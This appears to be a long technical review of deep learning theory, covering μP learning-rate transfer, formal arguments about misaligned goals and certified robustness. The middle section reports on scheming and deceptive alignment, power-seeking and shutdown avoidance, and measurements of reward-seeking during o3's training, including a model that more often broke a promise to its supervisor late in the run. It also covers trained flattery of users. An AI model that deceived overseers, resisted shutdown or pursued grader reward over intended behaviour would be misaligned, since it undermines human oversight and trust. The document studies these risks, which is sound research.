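Cerebras' *Train an LLM using Maximal Update Parameterization* documents the method for users of the company's hardware and refers to lessons from its Cerebras-GPT models. Kosson and colleagues also list MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among the language models trained with variants of μP. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files suggest that xAI used μP for Grok-2, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the 2022 work. The evidence for these last three is only suggestive, since the companies have not published their training recipes. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid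 Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) extends the rules to models that combine attention with recurrent layers.

### A proof for linear networks

For several years, nobody had proved that the best learning rate converges as a network grows. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) proved it for deep networks without activation functions. In its setup, ordinary gradient descent trains only the L hidden weight matrices, and the first and last layers keep their random starting values.

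After one step, the output of such a network is a polynomial in the learning rate η. Under μP, the coefficients of η², η³ and higher powers vanish as the width grows, so the output becomes linear in η. For a single training example whose input numbers have size 1, the starting output also vanishes, and the output after one step tends to ηLy, where L is the number of hidden matrices and y is the label. This equals y when η = 1/L, so with ten hidden matrices the best learning rate tends to 0.1. The distance from the limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Hayou also proves convergence for later steps.

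In this set-up, μP differs from the standard scaling only in the initial size of the last layer's weights. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate tends to zero as the network gets wider, so a rate tuned on a narrow network will be too high for a wide one. The best learning rate instead grows without bound under the NTK scaling.

The theorem gives a convergence rate, which most limit theorems lack, at least for the first step. But it covers a linear network trained on a fixed dataset, whereas language models train with Adam for many thousands of steps on data that grow with the model. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of μP is asymptotic and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. They cite evidence that a few statistics of the network converge quickly as width grows, and that these roughly determine the best settings. Lorenzo Noci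 and colleagues studied one of these statistics, the sharpness of the loss, in 2024. Since gradient descent becomes unstable at a sharpness of about 2/η, similar sharpness at different widths would help explain why similar learning rates work at those widths.

### Alignment after the first steps

Kosson and colleagues measured alignment while training language models with the LLaMA architecture and up to about a billion parameters. They divided the change an update makes to a layer's output, relative to the size of the update, by the contribution of the layer's existing weights, relative to the size of those weights. The μP derivation implies that this ratio is about the square root of the width, which is 11 at width 128 and 45 at width 2,048. The measured ratio depended on width at first, as assumed, but soon fell to about 1 at every width. So for most of training, the reason for giving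 wider networks relatively smaller updates did not apply.

Batch size is one cause. Each training step averages the gradients of B examples, so an example's own gradient and the B − 1 others all affect its output. The example's own gradient is fully aligned with its input. Each of the others is only randomly aligned, so at width C its effect is weaker by a factor of √C. If the other gradients are unrelated to one another, their combined effect is about √(B/C) times that of the example's own gradient. The LLaMA runs used batches of 1,048,576 tokens, so at width 2,048 the combined effect is about 23 times as large.

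The infinite-width limit keeps B fixed while C grows, so this term disappears. In practice B is hundreds of times larger than C, so the limit describes the opposite situation. The derivation works at the start of training because the gradients of different examples are then strongly correlated, and the updates align with most inputs at once. This correlation fades as training continues.

What kept the learning rates transferable, according to Kosson and colleagues, was mostly weight decay. This is the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step, by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength. Leaving aside a constant for the size of the layer, each Adam step adds about η² to the squared length of the weights, and decay removes about 2ηλ of that squared length. The two balance when the squared length is η/(2λ). From then on, each step changes the weights by a fraction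 of about

η ÷ √(η/(2λ)) = √(2ηλ).

The percentage by which each step changes the weights depends on the learning rate η and the weight decay λ only through their product, ηλ. With η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, each step changes the weights by about 2.8%. If the network becomes 16 times as wide and μP divides η by 16, the change per step falls to 0.7%. If developers also multiply λ by 16, a practice called independent weight decay, ηλ stays the same and the change per step remains about 2.8%.

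Independent weight decay therefore eventually cancels the smaller relative updates that μP prescribes for wider networks. Several groups had already reported that μP needs independent weight decay for good transfer, and the LLaMA runs confirmed this. Learning rates transferred well with independent weight decay, poorly with standard weight decay, and somewhere in between with none.

On this account, the μP rule mainly makes the start of training gentler. The relative updates begin 16 times smaller than they would without the rule and gradually catch up. Developers already use warmup, which gradually raises the learning rate at the start of training, so Kosson and colleagues tried replacing the rule with more of it. Longer linear schedules did not work. An additional exponential warmup gave good transfer, but it could need tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. They still consider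 μP with independent weight decay a perfectly valid method. Niels Bohr's model of the atom was in a similar position for a while, since it gave the right Rydberg constant from a wrong picture of the electron.

Results from a different architecture suggest that the exponent depends on alignment. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, studied transformers that rescale their weights and activations to fixed lengths throughout training. They found partial alignment, between the two extremes in the one-layer derivation. Their rule divides the hidden layers' learning rate by m^(3/4), which is 8 for a network 16 times as wide. This transferred somewhat better than dividing by 16.

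They also found that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of training tokens, so it halves when a model trains on eight times as much text. Other researchers had measured the same relationship in ordinary transformers. A developer who scales up both the model and its data needs this correction in addition to the width rule.

### The embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, asked which parts of μP are responsible for its advantage. Their standard scaling already divides every learning rate by m, which leaves four differences from μP:

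| When the width grows m times | Standard scaling | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | Divide by m | Keep |
| Learning rate of the normalization layers, which rescale activations | Divide by m | Keep |
| Initial size of the output weights | Divide by √m | Divide by m |
| Attention scores, for vectors of length d | Divide by √d | Divide by d |

Kalra and Barkeshli trained GPT-style transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048 under all 16 combinations of these choices. For each combination they measured how well a simple formula predicted the loss, whether errors in the learning rate mattered more or less as width grew, and how low the loss would eventually go. The standard scaling was only slightly worse than μP on most of these measures, but its training was unstable, and the formula's error was about three times as large as under μP.

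Correcting only the embedding layer's learning rate made standard scaling perform as well as μP, and slowing the embedding layer in μP brought the instabilities back. When Kalra and Barkeshli slowed the layer partway through a run, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher, with larger increases when they slowed it earlier. They did not expect a layer that learns too slowly to destabilize a whole network, and they cannot fully explain it.

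The initial size of the output weights had a negligible effect in the transformer, even though it alone determined whether the learning rate transferred in Hayou's solvable linear networks. Kalra and Barkeshli suggest that warmup compensates for the larger output weights by steering training towards flatter regions of the loss.

Kalra and Barkeshli divided the hidden layers' learning rate by m in all 16 combinations, so they did not test whether that step is necessary. Kosson and colleagues did, by comparing it with leaving the learning rate alone. The two studies therefore don't conflict on that point, but they do disagree about how much weight decay explains. Kalra and Barkeshli found combinations that transferred reliably without weight decay, and unstable ones that weight decay could not fix.

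They also point out that μP assumes a fixed number of training steps as width grows. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters and therefore the number of steps. Under these conditions, stronger weight decay made transfer less robust, and the correct way to scale it is still unknown. Their models had at most about a billion parameters, with one dataset and one random initialization for each configuration.

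### Transfer across depth

Large models are usually deeper as well as wider. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running vector, so the sum over L blocks can grow with depth. Theorists control this by multiplying each block's output by L^(−α). If the blocks' outputs are unrelated, their sum grows roughly as √L and α = ½ keeps it stable, but stability requires α = 1 if they all point the same way.

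Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 for α = ½ because it lets different layers learn more diverse features. But their argument has a gap when a block contains two weight matrices in a row, as transformer blocks do. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to a term in which both matrices change at once.

Suppose L = 100 and α = ½, so each block's output is multiplied by 0.1. For the whole network's output to change by about 1, each block should contribute about 0.01. A change of 0.1 in one matrix does this, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The term that multiplies the changes in both matrices is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per block, or 0.1 in total, and it vanishes as the network becomes deeper. Each block then behaves as if it were linear in its weights, which is the lazy regime within a single block. With α = 1, the matrices can change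 by about 1 and the term does not vanish.

In tests on transformers similar to GPT-2, Zheng and colleagues found that learning rates transferred robustly across width and depth with α = 1, but often failed to transfer with α = ½. Nolan Dey and colleagues had reported the same in 2025, but another group observed transfer with both values. Shigida and colleagues conclude that transfer with α = 1 is uncontested and that the other cases are unsettled. Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which of the two limits is more important to study.

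### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues treat μP as a leading example of what they call learning mechanics, a theory of training that would predict coarse, aggregate quantities such as the loss. It would favour accurate predictions for typical networks over rigorous worst-case bounds, and experiments would check every major step. They compare the scaling rules with the Reynolds number, which is calculated from a fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the width of its pipe. It indicates whether the flow will be turbulent, even though nobody can solve the equations for turbulent flow. Similarly, μP predicts how a learning rate should change with width without predicting what the network learns.

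Lawrence Chan, unpersuaded by Simon and colleagues, argues in *Quick Paper Review* that they make a stronger case for the existence of some theory than for its usefulness or breadth. Chan also finds the applications they cite weak. Chan thinks the field has mostly explained facts that were already known, and that the exception, μP, does not need the theory because developers could find the rules by experiment or derive them from a toy model such as a multi-layer linear network. Chan adds that deep learning engineers say these theories have not been useful for large language models. If that includes μP, it is hard to reconcile with the models that used μP.

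Chan is right about the toy models. The one-layer derivation uses no infinite limit, and Zheng and colleagues describe a linear network trained for one step on one example as the standard setting for deriving μP. Some developers instead work experimentally, fitting a formula to the best learning rates at several sizes and extrapolating, but Kalra and Barkeshli note that such fits need searches that take a lot of compute and may fail outside the range they cover. Yang and Hu arrived at μP by asking which infinite-width limits learn features, and the fact that the rule can now be derived in a few lines does not show that anyone would have looked for it without that question.

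A commenter on the review concluded instead that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about language models, the important complexity probably lies in the data. Chan replied that experiments with random labels had already shown in 2016 that the data matter, and that much simpler mathematics had led to tools that at least one leading laboratory uses in production.

In the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Dmitry Vaintrob defended theory by comparing solvable toy networks and infinite-width limits to the partial results of early physics. He imagined people who feared that the sun would destroy the earth and had only the physics of the years before the Second World War. They would have rough idealizations, such as treating the sun as a perfect radiator. They would also have one small system that they understood well, the hydrogen atom, and a few limits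 that each described part of the problem. Work on these pieces led to the modern theory of matter, even though none of them explained the sun and a critic at the time might have concluded that physicists were on the wrong track.

Chan answered that physicists before the war knew far more about the sun than this suggests. By the 1920s they knew that it contained hydrogen and helium, and that a helium nucleus weighs about 0.7% less than four hydrogen nuclei. Arthur Eddington argued from this difference that fusion powers the sun. Deep learning theory has no comparable account of how training produces capable systems. Chan's own comparison was to Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the sun was about 20 million years old, far too young to fit the evidence from biology. More work with the same physics would not have corrected the estimate, because that physics lacked radioactivity and relativity.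 A new theory of learning should therefore come with either a clearly identified new insight or striking experimental results.

Vaintrob conceded the historical points and named such an insight. The NTK describes small departures from a trivial solution, while mean-field theory starts from solutions in which the network has already learned something. Vaintrob added that mean-field theory, unlike the NTK, reproduces the algorithm that networks learn for modular addition. Some of the work behind these claims was unpublished, so outsiders could not yet check it. The analogy with physics cannot settle the matter, because it fits Kelvin's failed theory as well as it fits the theories that succeeded.

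Chan partly conceded soon afterwards, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had thought μP was the achievement of one brilliant individual, and then learned how much it owed to earlier work. A group at Google Brain had studied how signals pass through random deep networks, and Yang had collaborated with some of its members. This work and the mean-field papers of 2018 formed a research tradition that built on its own results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. Chan still thought researchers were far from establishing a theory that explains generalization or which features a network learns.

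One reader of that post found μP interesting but could not see how it would lead to a deep understanding relevant to safety, since it only keeps the activations at a stable size. Chan agreed. μP might have one indirect benefit, which is to discourage people from using the NTK as a model of real networks, though Chan doubted that many still did. Its use for safety is limited because the same rule would set the learning rate whether a model was being trained to be honest or to deceive.

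## Formal results in arguments about misaligned goals

Two other formal arguments, unlike the μP rules, are meant to predict which goals a model will acquire. One is based on counting the networks that would do well in training, and the other on counting the rewards an agent could be given. Alignment researchers have cited both as reasons to expect that trained systems will pursue aims their developers did not intend.

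### What the counting argument counts

Training acts on a model's behavior, so it cannot distinguish two models that behave alike in training for different reasons. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger considered a model that has some long-term goal and understands that it is in training. Such a model has a reason to behave as its developers wish, because otherwise training would change its goal. Almost any long-term goal gives it this reason, so a great many hidden goals fit the training data, while only one goal, or a few versions of it, is intended. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls models with such hidden goals schemers. The general pattern, described in *counting arguments in ai safety*, is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

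How many more Xs there are depends on the measure. The simplest measure gives every function the same weight. Suppose a network has fitted its training images and must now sort 100 new ones into two classes. There are 2^100 ways to label the new images, all compatible with the training data, and only about one in 65 quadrillion gets 90 or more right. Under this measure, a network that fits its training data would almost never do well on new images.

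A second measure is parameter volume, the share of random weight settings that compute a given function. For example, the network f(x) = a·ReLU(wx), with a and w drawn from bell curves centered at zero, can compute any line f(x) = cx for positive x. The line with c = 0 is only one of infinitely many, but half of all settings compute it, because the ReLU outputs zero whenever w is negative.

A third measure gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L). One 10-bit program then weighs as much as 2^20, or about a million, 30-bit programs. This changes the argument about goals, because it takes about 20 bits to single out one of a million hidden goals. If each schemer's program consists of some shared machinery plus those 20 bits, the million schemers together weigh only as much as the shared machinery alone. The number of goals cancels out, leaving only the length of that machinery to compare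 with the length of the intended goal's description.

Hubinger compared how many bits it takes to specify the intended goal and a schemer's goal. The intended goal may take many bits, while a schemer can have a simple goal and use its general knowledge to work out what its developers want. But working this out takes extra computation every time. Nobody knows either description length for a real network, so the comparison is not yet quantitative.

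### Gradient descent and random sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Chris Mingard and colleagues tested whether parameter volume is a good measure for trained networks. They trained small image and text classifiers many times from different random starts and recorded how often training produced each labelling of a small test set, typically of 100 examples. They compared these frequencies with the probability that a randomly drawn network that fits the training data would give the same labels.

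The two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated, and both favoured labellings with few errors. Optimizer and batch size had smaller effects. On these tasks, then, counting parameter settings predicts the outcome fairly well, while counting functions predicts it very poorly.

It would be a stretch to apply this result to hidden goals. Almost no random network fits thousands of images, so instead of drawing networks until one did, Mingard and colleagues calculated the second probability mainly from the Gaussian-process limit, which describes infinitely wide networks. They also identified each function by its labels on a test set of 100 examples. Two networks that agree on those examples count as the same function even if one behaves very differently on one input in a million, which is how a schemer would differ from an honest model.

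The mathematics behind the result shows that complex functions occupy small volumes of parameter space, but it doesn't show that every simple function occupies a large one. An intended goal could be simple to describe and still occupy very little of the space.

### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict severe overfitting, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, as in the example with 100 images. Trained networks nevertheless generalize, so an argument of this form has already led to a false conclusion about neural networks.

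Belrose and Pope object to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing favours one over another. A standard problem with this rule is that its answer depends on how the possibilities are described. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If all lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than half a metre. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has an inner goal separate from its behavior. If it doesn't, training can't be a random draw from a list of such goals.

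Hubinger replied that the objection works against counts of functions, but that the right count is over parameter settings or programs, which favours functions that generalize. Evidence from small networks supports this last point. In 2025 Adam Scherlis and Belrose developed a faster way to estimate the volume around a trained network, and found that overfitted networks sat in smaller regions. But once programs have unequal weights, the large number of possible hidden goals no longer supports the conclusion, and someone has to show that schemers occupy more volume than honest models do.

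Carlsmith had already distinguished a strict counting argument from a hazy one. In the strict version, training will probably produce a schemer because so many of the possible models are schemers. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith relied mainly on the hazy version and put the probability of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently advanced, goal-directed systems trained with standard methods. The hazy version is harder to refute, mostly because it is a weaker claim.

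Another reply is that networks avoid overfitting today because engineers spent decades finding methods that prevent it, and that no comparable methods exist for scheming. This is partly right, since regularization helped in the ImageNet experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. But the network still classified most photographs correctly without it, so most of its success did not come from techniques added to prevent overfitting.

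The better reply is that good test accuracy does not count against scheming. Overfitting produces errors on new examples from the same source as the training data, whereas a schemer, by hypothesis, misbehaves only in situations that differ from training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway. It had learned the wrong goal, even though it generalized well to new levels of the usual kind.

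That wrong goal was hardly a random draw from all the goals compatible with training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training pipelines and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features helped drive the agents' behavior. If that holds more widely, a forecaster would do better to ask which features stand out in training than to count the goals compatible with it.

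Such experiments could also provide evidence against the argument itself, which ordinary training results cannot do. Researchers could train many agents in a setting where the intended goal and many others earn the same reward, then test them in a new setting where those goals lead to different behavior. If nearly all the agents pursued the intended goal, counting goals would have failed to predict the result in that setting. To test the volume version, researchers would also need to estimate how much of the parameter space each goal occupies and check whether training finds the goals in those proportions.

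### The power-seeking theorem

The second argument is based on a theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), in which Alexander Turner and colleagues studied Markov decision processes. These consist of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The left button shuts it down (outcome A), and the right button opens a room where it can choose outcome B, C or D.

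The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In six of them A has the highest reward, so the optimal policy presses the left button. In the other 18 it presses the right button and avoids shutdown. Any four different rewards would give the same counts. With only B and C in the room, there are six ways to assign three different rewards, and the optimal policy presses the right button in four of them.

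The theorem extends this count to much larger problems. If the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, then for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent can expect from there, averaged over reward functions. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average is ½ when only A is available and ¾ when the agent can choose the best of B, C and D. Optimal policies thus tend to move towards states with more power.

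Timing can reverse the result. Suppose the outcomes in the room arrive one step later than shutdown, and the agent values a reward one step away at γ times an immediate one. With the same random rewards, going right is optimal with probability ¾γ, which is 67.5% for γ = 0.9 and 37.5% for γ = 0.5. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring that the copied options match in timing, or that the agent cares about the distant future as much as the present.

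The count also depends on how finely the rewards distinguish outcomes. If rewards can differ between shutdown in the morning, at noon and in the evening, each button leads to three outcomes and the preference for the right button disappears. The cube factory example has the same problem.

The theorem is about an optimal policy for a reward function drawn from a distribution that treats the outcomes symmetrically. In practice, developers choose rewards deliberately, and a company that wants its system to accept shutdown can pick one of the six orders that favour A. Training also stops well short of the optimum, and the theorem has no error term for policies that are merely good.

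### From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner later became one of the strongest critics of using the theorem in forecasts. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Turner, argues that reward changes a network's weights so that some computations become more common, and that the resulting network need not represent reward, let alone maximize it. Turner has also written of sometimes fantasizing about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are relevant to forecasting what reinforcement learning produces. The mathematics is still correct, and Turner objects only to how it is applied.

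In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its inputs, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If the procedure is easier to redirect towards the larger set than away from it, most inputs lead to the larger set. This result does not depend on the agent's intelligence. An agent that always picks the worst of the four outcomes also presses the right button in 18 of the 24 orders.

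Applying this result to a trained network requires treating the whole of training as the decision procedure, with the reward function as its input. Exploration then matters, because an agent that never enters the room during training learns nothing about B, C and D, so changing their rewards has no effect on it. Turner and Tadepalli discuss this problem for Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which agents that explore poorly rarely get beyond the first room. The theorem does not establish retargetability, which has to be checked for each training method.

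In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár consider all the goals compatible with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them at random. If training never reached A, B, C or D, all 24 ways of ranking them fit those rewards equally well, and in a new situation the agent avoids shutdown with probability ¾.

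One argument combines the power-seeking theorem with the counting argument and has the weaknesses of both. It assumes that the agent has learned a reward function, acts optimally on it in unfamiliar situations, and is indifferent in advance between unseen outcomes. Networks don't meet the last condition, because a correction at one input carries over to similar inputs, an effect the neural tangent kernel measures. An agent that accepted shutdown many times in training may therefore well accept it in a new setting.

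A direct test would take little compute. An experimenter could train small networks on the two-button problem with all 24 orders, using many random starts, and count how often they go right. If they did so about half the time, that would show that the training method is not retargetable enough for the theorem to apply. To test Krakovna and Kramár's version, the experimenter would hold back the four outcomes until after training. Neither test would provide much evidence about language models, because pretraining gives them a great deal of information about shutdown before they receive any reward.

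### Measuring reward-seeking within a training run

More recent work begins with trained language models. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model could learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

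In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues test whether a model follows the grader's preferences or users' preferences by changing what it believes those preferences are. They fine-tune two copies of the model on invented documents such as news articles and training manuals. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy uses single quotation marks than the second, so a positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. The documents give users the opposite preference because a model that learned only the grader's might infer that users share it.

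They applied this measurement to four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, while conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. This was a genuine test, because the measurement could have shown a similar rise for every authority, or no rise. But the evidence for a rise was mixed on two of the four tests they examined most closely.

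The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it cannot finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often models from early and late in the run broke the promise.

| Model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

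When the late model believed that honesty would benefit it, it was the more honest of the two. A test of its honesty under that belief alone would have missed the problem.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps mostly pointed to the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the original model already favoured the grader. A positive gap by itself is therefore weaker evidence than a change in the gap during training.

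They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one of the style choices, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, notes that this matches Redwood's own view that gpt-oss-120b had taken up cheating more thoroughly.

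The main result, on o3, still comes from one run at one company. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This counts against any claim that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward. It doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently, but the different results need an explanation.

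### Equations for the spread of traits

A theory of such changes should connect them to what happens at each training step. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology in 1970. Let s be a score for some trait of an answer, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the average score. Let ω be the factor by which a training step changes an answer's probability. Then

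change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs],

where Cov is the covariance, E the average over the model's answers before the step, and Δs any change in the score of the answer itself. A flattering answer remains flattering whichever model writes it, so for traits of this kind the second term is zero.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones flatter the user. One training step raises the share of correct answers to 60%, so ω is 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%, although the reward depended only on correctness. This increase of 0.06 equals the covariance between ω and flattery.

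Unlike the power-seeking theorem, this equation describes the trained model itself and assumes neither an optimal policy nor a symmetric distribution. But it is nearly useless for forecasting, because ω is known only after the step. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The equation's estimates closely followed the measured changes in how often the model accepted wrong suggestions. Since the equation is an identity, that agreement is mainly a check on the sampling. The more informative finding is that when the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong one.

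Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a related framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis from a toy model in which, given enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

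A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose one answer in 100 uses a trick that works in only one environment, and one in a million comes from reward-seeking, or reasoning about the grader, which works in every environment. Each training step in an environment where a strategy works multiplies its weight by 1.01. After 2,000 steps in a single environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 10,000 times as common. If the 2,000 steps are instead split evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick grows for only 200 steps while reward-seeking grows for all 2,000. Reward-seeking ends up about 6,000 times as common as any one trick.

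The calculation assumes that both strategies score equally well and that tricks never carry over between environments. It also leaves out a third strategy, doing what the developers intended. If the graders are accurate, that strategy works in every environment too, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. Reward-seeking has an advantage where graders reward something other than the intended behavior.

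Unlike the older arguments, these predictions can be tested by measurement. Developers could train copies of one model on few or many environments, using the same amount of computation for each copy, and compare their grader gaps. If the gap did not grow with the variety of environments, or grew just as much when every grader was accurate, that would be evidence against the explanation.

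## Certified robustness to small input changes

A robustness certificate proves that an existing network's answer for one particular input stays the same under every small enough change to that input. Few theorems about neural networks come so close to a guarantee about a deployed model. The arguments about goals, by contrast, try to predict what training will produce.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013 and 2014, groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently found that input changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Szegedy's group named the altered inputs adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 review of the field by Brau, Piras and colleagues, reports that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

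Testing a classifier with random noise reveals little about the worst case. Suppose a linear classifier's score is the sum of 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1. If every value moves up or down at random by 0.004, about one grey level out of 255, the score changes by about √3,072 × 0.0004 = 0.02. If every change pushes the score the same way, it changes by 3,072 × 0.0004 = 1.2, or 55 times as much.

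Engineers proposed many defences and tested them against known attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from one conference and defeated six completely and one partially. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more. Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs found by a search, is the main defence that has withstood such attacks. It gives no guarantee either, because the search is approximate.

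*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest between attackers and defenders as a game of cat and mouse, in which an attacker needs only one gap that the defender has missed. A proof of robustness appealed to researchers because it covers every input change up to a given size, including those that no known attack would find.

### Exact verification

A ReLU network is linear once we fix which units are active. A program could therefore verify the network by solving a linear problem for every pattern of active units, but 300 units have about 10^90 patterns. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that always ran in polynomial time would show that P equals NP. The 3-SAT algorithms known as of October 2026 don't provide such a method, because their running time grows faster than any polynomial.

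NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' own program proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Larger networks usually need an incomplete verifier, which replaces each ReLU with a simpler region that contains its graph. In exact arithmetic, such a verifier is sound, meaning it never certifies an unstable prediction, but it may fail to certify a stable one.

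### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r moves its output by at most Lr, where both distances are Euclidean. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin M is the gap between the two highest scores.

When the whole list of scores moves by at most Lr, two of them can approach each other by at most √2·Lr. This worst case occurs when one score falls by Lr/√2 and the other rises by the same amount. No other class can overtake the winner until √2·Lr reaches M, so the prediction is constant within a radius of

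r = M ÷ (√2·L).

If L is known, computing the certificate takes one run of the network and a division. A large margin does not guarantee robustness by itself. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but an input change of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. The other network, designed to have L = 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24, which a margin of only 0.34 is enough to certify.

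We can bound a network's Lipschitz constant L by multiplying the constants of its layers, but the result is often far too large. Twenty layers that each stretch some direction by a factor of 1.5 give a bound of about 3,300, even if the layers' worst directions don't line up and no input is stretched that much. Engineers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths, so that every factor is 1.

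In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters. They also proved that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it does nothing more than shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels, which takes almost no computation.

### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that comes with a certificate. To classify an input, the program adds random bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, asks the original classifier for its answer, and repeats this many times. The most frequent answer wins. If the top class has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has p₂, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the winner stays the same within a radius of

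(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the probability below it. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

If a two-class classifier has a flat boundary and 90% of the noisy copies land on one side, the boundary is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 away, and moving the input that far toward it produces a tie. The proof shows that no other two-class classifier with the same probabilities can lose its majority after a smaller move.

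Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a real network, so researchers estimate it, typically from 100,000 noisy copies with a 0.1% chance of error. Even if the network gives every copy the same label, this shows only that p₁ is at least about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which destroys detail in the image. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues reduced this problem by running each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it.

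### Certified accuracy

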